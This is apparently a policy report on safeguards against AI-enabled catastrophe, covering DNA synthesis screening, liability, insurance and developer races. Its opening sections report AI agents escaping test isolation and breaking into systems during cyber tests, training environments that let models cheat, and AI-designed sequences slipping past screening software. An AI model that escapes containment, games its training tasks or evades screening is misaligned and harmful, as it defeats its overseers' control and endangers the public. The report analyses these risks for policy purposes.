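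Skilled attention and time were scarcer than money. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. When it stopped all changes for about a month to catch up, it found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Training on such environments can make a model more likely to break rules to finish a task. More thorough vetting would have required more reviewers or slower training. Similarly, OpenAI could have kept its cyber tests closed after July 5 until it understood what the agents had been doing. If investment includes staff time and delay, both cases suggest under-investment, though the right place to invest looks more obvious in hindsight than it did then.

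After the incidents, both companies paused some training and testing, and they have since tightened their rules. Anthropic asks outside testers to verify the network isolation before every test, check that the task has a solution, and first let the model try to escape under close supervision. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it designed that monitoring knowing what had happened, and staff had already received two alerts without stopping the tests for long. A new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This will sometimes interrupt harmless research, and the rule will only work if the company accepts those interruptions when it is in a hurry.

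## Safeguards outside the AI companies

A person who runs a stolen or open-weight model faces none of the developer's filters, but still has to turn a design into a working virus. Laboratories routinely order DNA from commercial suppliers, and a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whichever model the customer used. If a virus is released, health agencies can spot the outbreak early, investigators can trace its source, and protective equipment can slow its spread. Against cyberattacks, the closest equivalent is repairing software flaws before anyone exploits them.

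### How DNA suppliers check orders

Synthesis screening means checking what a customer orders and who the customer is. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes two stages. Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of "sequences of concern", such as genes that make a controlled virus more harmful or that produce a toxin. Staff review any match or near-match. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity and employer, checks the name against lists of restricted parties, and considers whether the customer has a plausible scientific purpose for the order and a suitable laboratory. Most orders pass the automatic check without delay, and suppliers reject few.

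Industry and US guidance on screening DNA orders covers those longer than 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA). Shorter pieces have many everyday uses, such as diagnostic tests, so screening them would affect many customers. But laboratories can join short pieces into longer ones, so the cut-off leaves a gap. Each supplier also keeps its own database of flagged sequences, so two companies may treat the same order differently. Laboratories with benchtop machines can make their own DNA without ordering from a supplier. A 2024 US framework asked the makers of these machines to screen as well, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, it set no binding rules outside federally funded research.

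Nobody knows how many suppliers screen. RAND Europe cites a survey of 1,000 companies in 81 countries, of which 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. Coverage is better when measured by sales. Five large suppliers account for roughly 45 to 50 percent of the world's gene synthesis revenue, and all five belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening. The consortium's claim to represent about 80 percent of the market dates from 2009, and nobody has verified it. High coverage by sales helps with careless customers, who will mostly use a big supplier, but a determined attacker needs to find only one company that doesn't screen.

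AI makes the first stage harder because a design tool may be able to change a protein's sequence enough to look unfamiliar while keeping its function. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a Microsoft team used openly available tools to get such sequences past screening software, then patched the software. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary source, puts the detection rate after the patch at about 97 percent. Drew Endy, a bioengineer who was not part of the team, doubted that the patch would be enough. He and his colleagues asked whether it is easier to design a new harmful function with AI or to detect one that nobody has seen before. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* similarly argues that fixed lists could quickly fall behind because the data needed to extend them arrive slowly and unevenly.

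A 97 percent detection rate would still make repeated attempts risky. If each detection were independent, a customer who placed two such orders with the same supplier would set off at least one flag 99.9 percent of the time, though similar designs would tend to be missed together. Someone also has to act on the flag. The suppliers RAND Europe interviewed had contacts in Britain and the United States but knew of no authority in the EU that would take a report of a suspicious order, and they did not know what happened after a report.

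### Who is legally bound

As of late 2026, none of the three jurisdictions appears to require every DNA supplier to screen.

In the United States, the 2024 framework for DNA synthesis screening required recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that declared they followed it. An executive order paused the framework in May 2025, according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The order also announced that the government would seek mandatory screening regardless of how a researcher was funded. The policy that followed covers only federally funded science, as the security nonprofit NTI explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It does not apply to suppliers that sell only to privately funded customers.

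A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would close this gap. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who head OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking for universal screening and record-keeping. Congress had not passed a law when Hindustan Times reported on the letter in the autumn.

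The United Kingdom has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. In the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, ministers promised to decide within a year whether to make the guidance legally binding. A month later, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said one option was to amend existing laws to require companies to check that their customers are legitimate and inform the authorities.

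EU law does not require screening either. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, and governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating it when RAND Europe published its study.

### What screening costs

RAND Europe assumes that a supplier spends €100 to investigate each flagged order. It calls this a cautious figure, since some companies cite about $20 for a customer check. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) says that free, open-source screening software has lowered suppliers' costs.

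The total for society is much larger. RAND Europe estimates that mandatory screening across the EU would bring average net benefits of about €4.6 billion a year and €6 of benefit for every €1 of cost. If both figures use the same accounting, the cost is about €0.9 billion a year. That is close to the size of the entire EU market for synthetic DNA and RNA, which market analysts put at $0.8 to $1.1 billion. Suppliers would have to investigate nine million flagged orders a year to spend that much on checks, so most of the cost must come from paperwork at research organizations and from the value of research that screening delays, alters or drives abroad. A regulator could reduce the total more by speeding up the checks than by lowering what suppliers spend on them.

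Franz and colleagues cite a British estimate of about £3.50 of benefit per £1 spent. It appears to come from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose model RAND Europe adapted, so this estimate and RAND Europe's are not independent evidence. Both also depend on guesses about how often very rare disasters would happen.

The estimates for weaker policies help explain why the voluntary system has gaps. RAND Europe estimates that voluntary EU guidance would bring a net benefit of €193 million a year, about a twenty-fourth of its estimate for mandatory screening, and that making screening a condition of EU research funding would bring €1.1 billion. A company that screens may charge more or deliver later than one that doesn't, and its customers can switch. In The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, a DNA supplier calls for a mandate for this reason, and also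 for better screening technology. A mandate would do little if the software could no longer recognize dangerous sequences.

### RAND's nine measures

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND 2026), published in August, proposes nine measures because an attacker can get around any single one. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said in an interview with RAND that the report considers disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. She put confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, so the threshold is roughly 70 million deaths, 28 times as many as in the epidemic in Righetti's main scenario.

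| Purpose | Number of measures | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Includes safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive AI systems |
| Restrict access to materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers for biological precursors |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response |
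| Detect misuse | 2 | Live monitoring of how people use AI models; sharing of warning signs between companies, agencies and governments |

RAND recommends different measures for different attackers. A lone individual with little money or training may have no alternative if a supplier refuses an order or a model withholds an answer. A state programme can train its own specialists and make its own DNA, but it may still hold back if an attack would cost too much or if investigators would probably identify it. RAND also recommends better detection for such attackers, because they can work around barriers. The signs they leave can look harmless one at a time, and no single company or agency would see them all.

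Outbreak response is a form of deterrence because an attacker gains less from releasing a virus that the target country can contain. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* highlights this part of the report. This reasoning applies best to a government with a military aim. An attacker who would be satisfied with a few hundred deaths, or who expects to die in the attack, has less reason to be deterred by good hospitals or investigators.

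Guerra told Axios that most biological data are freely available and that this has generally been a good thing, but she thinks only legitimate scientists should have access to the datasets most relevant to misuse. Restricting access this way might slow research in the same way as a strict classifier.

RAND finds that several of the measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Screening is the clearest case, because a customer rejected by an American supplier can order from abroad. Safeguards on American open-weight models would not affect models published elsewhere, and domestic surveillance will not detect a foreign outbreak until travellers bring it in. A stockpile of masks, however, protects a country's people whatever other countries do.

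Governments may not need a treaty to spread screening. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers would have a commercial reason to adopt screening if the United States made it a condition of access to its market. RAND Europe expects EU rules to have a similar effect, and estimates that wider international uptake would raise the net benefits by about half. Neither approach would affect suppliers that don't want American or European customers.

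### Finding and containing an outbreak

Early detection matters because infections multiply. In a hypothetical outbreak where the number of infections doubles every five days, detecting it 20 days sooner would mean catching it at one-sixteenth the size.

British health agencies have built several systems for detecting pathogens. One tests wastewater from 31 sites for 12 priority pathogens, so it would miss a virus that is not among them. Metagenomics, which reads the genetic material in a sample without targeting particular microbes, is better suited to detecting an engineered virus. Eighteen National Health Service sites now belong to a network for testing patients with severe respiratory illness this way. Diagnosis takes seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. In a related surveillance programme over the winter of 2025–26, metagenomics found a suspected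 cause of illness in more than 90 percent of about 900 samples. However, a hospital network can detect a virus only after someone has become seriously ill, by which time the virus may have spread widely.

Attribution has made less visible progress. The UK government reports holding its first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering. It also cites a success in a real case, in which it worked with Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands to identify the toxin epibatidine in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and they accused Russia of poisoning him. Navalny died in a Russian prison, so there were few other suspects. Investigators would have far more suspects for a virus that had passed through several countries. In the United States, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment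 in such forensic work, along with disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

Protective equipment can work even against a virus nobody has studied. The UK plans to replenish its stockpiles and arrange contracts for further supplies in a pandemic. These plans are part of a preparedness strategy that has about £1 billion in funding for measures including vaccines, treatments, surveillance and testing.

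### Repairing software faster

Fixing a security flaw stops all attackers from exploiting it, whether or not they use AI. In October 2026 the UK government promised £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for an AI-based National Cyber Shield, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

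In the same month, researchers reported a critical weakness in PHP, a programming language used across much of the web. According to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*, the flaw may have exposed millions of websites, and numerous governments took official sites offline while they patched it. Eastern Eye reported no known successful attacks at that point. Early access to powerful models helps defenders find such flaws first, but the operator of each affected site still has to install the repair, and many small organizations have nobody assigned to do this.

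### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 as part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The lab receives £100 million, and the other £65 million is for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint the government's description, lists the companies' commitments. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models for biology, will collaborate on research and provide tools.

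The lab will be an independent nonprofit that works closely with government health and defence agencies. Its first tasks are to detect emerging biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times reports that the lab also aims to ensure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, which is part of its broader mission of prevention but not one of its first tasks.

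Credits pay for the use of the companies' models and cannot pay a virologist or equip a building, so calling this a £300 million laboratory would be misleading. The credits probably also cost the companies less than their face value, since the companies run the models themselves. They would still be valuable if computing turns out to be the main limit on the lab's work.

### Whether outside defences are the better buy

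Outside defences keep working when attackers change models, which is the best argument for spending on them rather than on more safeguards inside AI companies. In Righetti's scenario, perfect safeguards on closed models would avert about 4,000 deaths. A permanent outside defence that averted only a tenth of the added deaths each year would match that total in three years and four months, and would continue to avert deaths after that. Many outside defences also reduce harm from natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so the risk from AI has to justify only part of their cost.

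That cost can be high, and most of it falls on taxpayers. The UK has announced more than £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, including £1 billion for a site in Surrey that the government describes mainly as an animal disease centre. The new Surrey facility should begin operating in 2033–34, according to Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm*. Smaller projects can be slow too. The hospital metagenomics network had a target of up to 30 NHS trusts and had reached 18 sites by July 2026.

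Outside defences depend on the goodwill of other companies and governments rather than that of AI developers. Voluntary screening relies on DNA suppliers who may lose sales by doing it, and a new administration paused the American screening framework after about a year. An AI company can at least put a classifier on its own service without waiting for Parliament or Congress to act.

The two kinds of safeguard are therefore poor substitutes for each other over the next few years. Safeguards on closed models might provide about four extra months, which is too little time to finish a research centre due in 2033 but may be enough to install software fixes or receive a large order of masks.

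## Harm that developers do not pay for

A developer pays for the safeguards on its own models, but most of the people they protect have no dealings with it. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a firm's transactions an externality. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river used by people downstream. The same argument about AI-enabled catastrophe has three premises:

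1. Most victims would not be the developer's customers, so they cannot reward it for safety or take their business elsewhere.
2. The developer would pay for only part of the damage.
3. A firm spends money on prevention only against losses that it expects to bear.

If all three are true, a developer will turn down some safeguards that would save society more than they cost, even if its managers are honest and well informed.

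### Victims who are not customers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt other people. If a coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a customer's platform, the customer can demand compensation or change suppliers. But if a model copies itself out of a test environment and commits cybercrimes, the victims may not be customers, and so may have no supplier to change.

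Many customers would also fall ill in an epidemic, but they would be exposed as members of the public, so switching to a more careful developer would not protect them. The premise therefore holds for biological attacks. It is weaker for AI agents, because the customer who deploys an agent is often the first to be harmed when it exceeds its instructions.

A catastrophe could also harm a developer's own shareholders. A pension fund with a small stake in an AI company could lose far more on its other investments in an AI-enabled epidemic than on that stake, so it has a financial reason to want more safeguards than the company would choose. But it would have to persuade the managers and the other owners, including founders who have most of their wealth in the company.

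### What a court could make a developer pay

In the United States, victims could sue under tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that developers already have a duty to take reasonable care not to injure anyone they foreseeably put at risk. A developer could plausibly be liable if a computer worm written during a test escaped because of poor containment, or if an AI agent told to make money hacked into bank accounts. It could also be liable if a criminal caused damage with a model that lacked reasonable safeguards.

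Victims would still face serious obstacles. They would have to trace their injury to the developer's carelessness, even though an attacker and several other companies might have been involved. Courts may also decide that the attacker's crime relieves the developer of liability, unless the developer could have foreseen it. The industry's own warnings about misuse make it harder for developers to argue that they couldn't, but American states disagree about when gun makers are liable for shootings, and they could disagree about AI too. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair. There was little if any case law on general-purpose models when van der Merwe and colleagues wrote.

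Negligence law requires victims to prove a lack of reasonable care, and courts consider only a narrow set of decisions when judging that care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares this to a car accident case, in which a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk but not whether the trip was worth the risk. He argues that a developer that had run the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak.

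### The judgment-proof problem

Victims who win in court can't collect more than the developer has. A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. The economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a firm spends *x* dollars on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes harm *H*. The firm can lose at most *A*, which is less than *H*. The expected cost to society, including the care, is *x + p(x)H*, but the expected cost to the firm is only *x + p(x)A*. The firm stops spending when another dollar on care would reduce its expected losses by less than a dollar, even though that dollar would still reduce the expected harm to society by about *H/A* dollars.

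Now suppose an epidemic would cause $20 trillion of harm, close to Righetti's main scenario, where the deaths amount to about $22 trillion at FEMA's value per life. The developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 50 percent chance of being held liable, so if the epidemic happens it expects to lose $500 billion, or 2.5 percent of the harm. A safeguard costs $3 billion a year and lowers the annual probability of the epidemic by half a percentage point. Each year it saves society an expected $100 billion, but it saves the developer only $2.5 billion, which is less than the safeguard costs, so a developer that considers only its own finances will decline it.

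With these figures, the developer would only buy safeguards that save society at least $40 for every dollar they cost. This assumes that the developer loses nothing if it escapes liability. If customers would leave or the government would close the company after such an epidemic, whatever a court decided, the developer would expect to lose the full $1 trillion. The safeguard would then save the developer $5 billion a year, so it would buy it. The developer would break even if the epidemic had a 60 percent chance of ruining it. But even a developer certain of ruin would refuse to pay $6 billion for the same safeguard, although society would still gain far more than that.

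Developers have even less incentive to make a catastrophe smaller. Suppose a safeguard left the probability of the epidemic unchanged but cut the harm from $20 trillion to $10 trillion. The developer would gain nothing, because a court judgment would bankrupt it either way.

The risk of bankruptcy also gives a firm a small incentive to spend on prevention, because if it goes bankrupt, it would have lost that money to victims anyway. At a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy, this would reduce the effective cost of the $3 billion safeguard by about $30 million, which is too little to change the decision.

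Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on how large the catastrophe is. Trout considers a loss of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Many start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors. His figures are from 2025, and both companies have become much more valuable since. A $1 trillion developer could easily pay for a disaster at California's $1 billion threshold. If it had a 50 percent chance of being held liable, it would expect to pay for half of that harm rather than 2.5 percent.

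*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. No AI company could pay damages on that scale. The problem of developers being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages they owe, therefore arises mainly in the largest catastrophes, which also account for much of the expected harm.

Developers might pay for even less of the harm they cause if governments rescue a developer they consider vital or cover the costs of emergency relief. Trout calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". But he found little sign of such help after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and a public backlash against AI would make a rescue less likely.

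### Do firms count only their own losses?

The third premise is false if taken literally, since Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management by AI developers is still voluntary. Companies may do some of it to protect their reputations or head off stricter laws, but the people who run them also have views about what is right. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. He takes this as a sign that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion in their decisions.

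Other motives and biases can lead a firm to spend less than the basic model predicts. Some people treat very small probabilities as zero, and founders tend to be optimistic about their own companies. Managers who expect to stay only a few years have little reason to prevent an accident that would probably happen after they leave. A start-up that is losing money may worry more about falling behind its rivals than about an unlikely lawsuit.

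Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a related selection effect. If developers release models whenever they judge the risk acceptable, those most eager to release will tend to be the ones that underestimate the risk, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter a company that is convinced its model is safe. The premise is still a useful description of financial pressure, but it cannot predict what a particular developer will spend.

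### Safety methods that rivals can copy

Some safety work also benefits people outside the firm because they can use its results. Friedman points out that a company can use a tool for detecting dangerous AI behaviour without using it up, and that rivals may easily copy the tool once it is public. Economists call such a tool a public good.

Suppose research costing $1 billion would produce a method that saves each of five developers $600 million. Together they would save $3 billion, but a developer that paid for all the research itself would lose $400 million. A developer that waits may get the method for free if a rival pays for the research. If all five wait for this reason, none of them does the research.

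More competitors can make under-investment worse. Trout notes that research costs about the same whether it protects a large business or a small one. As more firms divide the market, each has less business over which to recover that cost.

The problem affects research more than the daily running of safeguards. Anthropic's rivals can copy the design of its classifiers, but they have to pay for their own computing to run them. Developers have invested heavily in some safety research that also improves the product, such as training models on human feedback. Trout expects the greatest shortfall in exploratory work with no early commercial benefit. He cites a survey in which about 70 percent of machine-learning experts said safety research should have a higher priority. The survey is evidence of what researchers think, but it doesn't measure how much useful research is missing.

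Developers don't always wait for one another to develop safeguards. Anthropic published the design of its classifiers, and OpenAI released safety classifiers for others to use. Publishing can attract researchers, improve a company's reputation, and protect the company from the public reaction to a rival's accident. But publishing a method that already exists takes little extra work, so these examples are only weak evidence about research that no company has funded.

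Weil acknowledges that making developers pay for the harm they cause would not fully solve this problem. In the example, full liability might make the method more valuable to each developer, but each would still ignore what the others gain. He suggests prizes and government subsidies, and notes that philanthropists already fund a good deal of safety research.

### Where the market does reward safety

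A business that offers its customers an AI chatbot has good reason to want a safe one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation. The provider bears none of the loss directly, but agencies will pay more for a safer chatbot.

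The model has four stages. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety training, then bargains with each business over the fee for access. Each business then decides whether to add its own safety training, and finally they all compete for customers. More safety data reduces the cost of accidents, but each additional piece of data helps less than the one before.

Competition makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because lower accident costs help each business take customers from the others. When the provider invests more, the businesses may cut back on their own safety training, but total safety investment does not fall.

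The provider may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the money that its work saves the businesses. In one version, businesses pay a subscription and do some safety training themselves, and the provider's investment is proportional to

(*mφρλ*/*λₚ*)^(1/(1−*ρ*)).

Here *m* is the number of businesses, *φ* the provider's bargaining power, *ρ* a measure of how well its safety data carries over to their tasks, and *λ* and *λₚ* the costs of safety data for the businesses and the provider. The investment that maximizes industry profit has the same formula without *φ*. If *φ* and *ρ* are both one half, the provider invests a quarter of that amount. The businesses would gain from jointly paying the provider to invest more, but separate negotiations over fees don't produce such a deal. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard would raise investment, although a very strict one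 could make the provider leave the market.

Tsoy's results come from theory rather than data on real companies, and he excludes catastrophic risks from the analysis. That exclusion matters because the travel agency pays for a safer chatbot to avoid its own losses, but it has no comparable reason to pay for a lower chance of an epidemic, even if it could tell which model was safer.

Developers therefore have more commercial reason to prevent some routes to catastrophe than others. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or attacks strangers, so a developer can earn money by making agents keep to their instructions. Hardly any customer gains directly from a filter on weapons-related biology, and some scientists find that it blocks their work. Demand can even favour weaker safeguards, as it did when the platform redirected refused requests to a competitor.

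### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to treat advanced AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things are strictly liable, which means they pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. A developer would then have to consider whether to release a model at all, not just whether it had followed standard practice.

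Van der Merwe and colleagues object that strict liability could suppress useful AI, because a developer would pay for the harm its model causes but would not receive all the benefits, some of which go to people who don't pay it. Weil replies that if the benefits exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost through higher prices. That answer does not account for benefits to people who aren't customers. Subsidies could pay for those wider benefits while leaving the developer liable for harm, so it would still have a reason to adopt cheap safeguards.

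Even under strict liability, a judgment-proof company cannot pay for all the harm it causes. In the epidemic example, making liability certain would double the developer's expected saving to $5 billion, enough to justify the safeguard, but the company would still bear only 5 percent of the harm. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' actual losses, for accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The developer would compensate them and also pay punitive damages for having risked a disaster too large for anyone to insure.

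The main difficulty is that near misses have to be common. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $20 billion, Trout's limit, the maximum would be $20 trillion, the harm in the epidemic example. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the maximum falls to $200 billion.

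Software intrusions by AI agents may provide enough such cases, since developers disclosed several in 2026 alone, but biological attacks probably will not. An attacker who fails in the laboratory may leave nothing for a court to examine, and the first successful attack could itself be the catastrophe.

A court would also have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been. Damages based on the two ends of Righetti's interval would differ almost ninetyfold. Large penalties could discourage companies from looking for near misses. Anthropic found its agents' break-ins by reviewing its own tests, and under Weil's scheme the same review might have produced evidence for a very expensive lawsuit. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise a similar concern about negligence law, and suggest requiring companies to investigate and record risks, or treating those records as evidence of care.

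### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can partly restore a judgment-proof company's incentive to be careful. A company that could never pay a large claim can still pay a yearly premium. If the insurer charges less when the company is more careful, managers see the risk of a distant loss reflected in this year's budget. The government has to require the insurance, because a company gains little by insuring against damages it would never pay. Trout cites studies of environmental accidents in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes.

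An insured company also has less to lose from an accident, which can make it less careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than offset this loss of care.

A catastrophe caused by AI could exceed what insurers are able to pay. Trout's limit of $20 billion is 0.1 percent of the harm in the epidemic example. All American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which would cover less than 6 percent of that harm. Trout expects individual insurers to offer a few hundred million dollars of coverage at annual premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the insured amount, and he expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. Existing policies generally exclude nuclear harm, war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

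Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes compulsory insurance for only the few most advanced developers. It would cover named catastrophic risks up to at least $2 billion. Developers could not use a "pure captive", an insurance subsidiary that covers only its own parent, because they would in effect be checking themselves. He would prefer them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies pool the risk.

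At 10 percent of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford. But its price would do little to encourage expensive safeguards. Suppose the $3 billion safeguard lowered the chance of a claim by a quarter of a percentage point, counting the even odds that the developer is held liable. It would then save the insurer an expected $5 million a year. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, no developer would buy the safeguard for a discount of that size.

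Insurance would have to work mainly through the conditions an insurer sets and the research it funds. Trout points to car insurers, which jointly fund a research institute that tests vehicles. A single mutual insurer for AI developers could similarly pay for safety methods that no developer would fund alone. It would still have to judge risks with almost no history of claims. Trout finds that insurers have priced known dangers fairly well, but entirely unexpected ones, such as the terrorist attacks of September 2001, have caused ruinous losses.

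### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on how risky it was, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. American insurers already contribute to similar funds when one of them fails.

Suppose there are five developers worth $1 trillion each. The industry could pay up to $5 trillion of the $20 trillion in damages. With an even chance of liability, it would expect to bear 12.5 percent of the harm instead of 2.5 percent. The $3 billion safeguard would save the developer that installed it $2.5 billion, as before, but it would also save the other four a combined $10 billion, giving them a strong reason to demand the safeguard or help pay for it. Developers would also have more reason to share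 safety methods, because each would benefit when its rivals' models became safer.

The arrangement creates moral hazard if the others start paying too soon. If they took over after the responsible company had paid $200 billion, the safeguard would save that company only $500 million a year. Friedman's simplest solution is to require the responsible company to pay everything it can first, so that its stake doesn't shrink. But he worries about bankrupting a developer that is close to an important safety advance, or whose staff and technology might pass to a less careful owner. Alternatives include having the others start paying earlier but charging safer companies smaller shares, or providing loans that the responsible company must repay. He also argues that moral hazard would give rivals a stronger reason to watch one another.

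That argument assumes that they can. A developer would have to let competitors inspect some of its most valuable secrets, and the proposed law might need an exemption from antitrust rules. In a large enough catastrophe, the scheme would also bankrupt the entire industry, which a government might well refuse to allow. Friedman acknowledges that rivals would have little to fear if courts rarely found developers liable.

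### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear law combines several of these ideas. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance, limited their liability, and had the government cover part of the remaining risk. In 1975 Congress added a second layer, in which all operators contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. Friedman's proposal is very similar.

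At first, shared liability did not lead the operators to supervise one another effectively. According to Trout, they created a strong industry body only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, four years after Congress added the shared layer. He suggests one reason is that operators pay into this layer after an accident, so they had no regular bill to remind them of the risk. Individual insurance had not prevented the accident either, even though the insurer's engineers inspect plants and adjust premiums based on what they find.

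After the accident, the operators recognized that another failure anywhere could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. They also formed a mutual insurer that accepts only members of the institute and sets premiums using the institute's inspections. Because of the results, Trout considers the industry an unusually effective example of self-regulation.

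AI developers would find this harder to copy. American nuclear operators were mostly utilities with their own territories, so they could share safety knowledge without helping a competitor win customers. Engineers also understood reactors better than anyone understands frontier models. Weil criticizes the liability cap in particular because, although a cap may help compensate victims quickly, it removes the incentive to prevent damage above it. He also thinks the wider system of nuclear regulation almost entirely stifled the industry, which would be a large loss if it happened to AI.

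The nuclear industry's self-regulation also had government power behind it. Federal regulators could revoke a plant's licence, and the institute once got two executives removed by passing damaging information to the regulators. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that, if forced to choose, governments should prefer direct regulation of AI to reliance on lawsuits. A rule requiring the $3 billion safeguard would apply before anyone was hurt, whether or not the developer could pay for the damage from an epidemic. But the regulator would have to know that the safeguard worked, and developers usually know more about their models than regulators do.

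## Competition between developers

A developer that wants to be careful may still under-invest in safeguards if it expects a less careful rival to overtake it. Every company might prefer a slower and safer race, but none can slow the others by slowing down alone. A simple game shows when this problem arises and how large the losses must be before it disappears.

### A race between two firms

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast firm wins 80 percent of the time. A fast winner has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful winner has a 1 percent chance. If there is a disaster, each firm loses *C*, whichever of them caused it.

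When one firm is fast and the other careful, the chance of a disaster is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 percent. The fast firm can then expect 80 − 0.082*C* and the careful one 20 − 0.082*C*. With *C* at 50, a firm's expected results are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 49.5 | 15.9 |
| Firm is fast | 75.9 | 45 |

Each firm gets more by being fast, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 45 each, although each would get 49.5 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. People outside the two firms fare even worse, because the chance of a disaster is 10 percent instead of 1 percent and *C* doesn't include the harm to them.

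The game supports the common objection that developers have no reason to race if a catastrophe would hurt them too, but only when *C* is very large. Against a careful rival, a firm that races gains 30 in expected prize money and raises the chance of a disaster by 7.2 percentage points, so it will stay careful only if *C* is above about 417, more than four times the prize. Against a racing rival, a careful firm still gives up 30 but lowers the chance of a disaster by only 1.8 points, because the rival will probably win anyway. Racing therefore remains the best reply until *C* reaches about 1,667.

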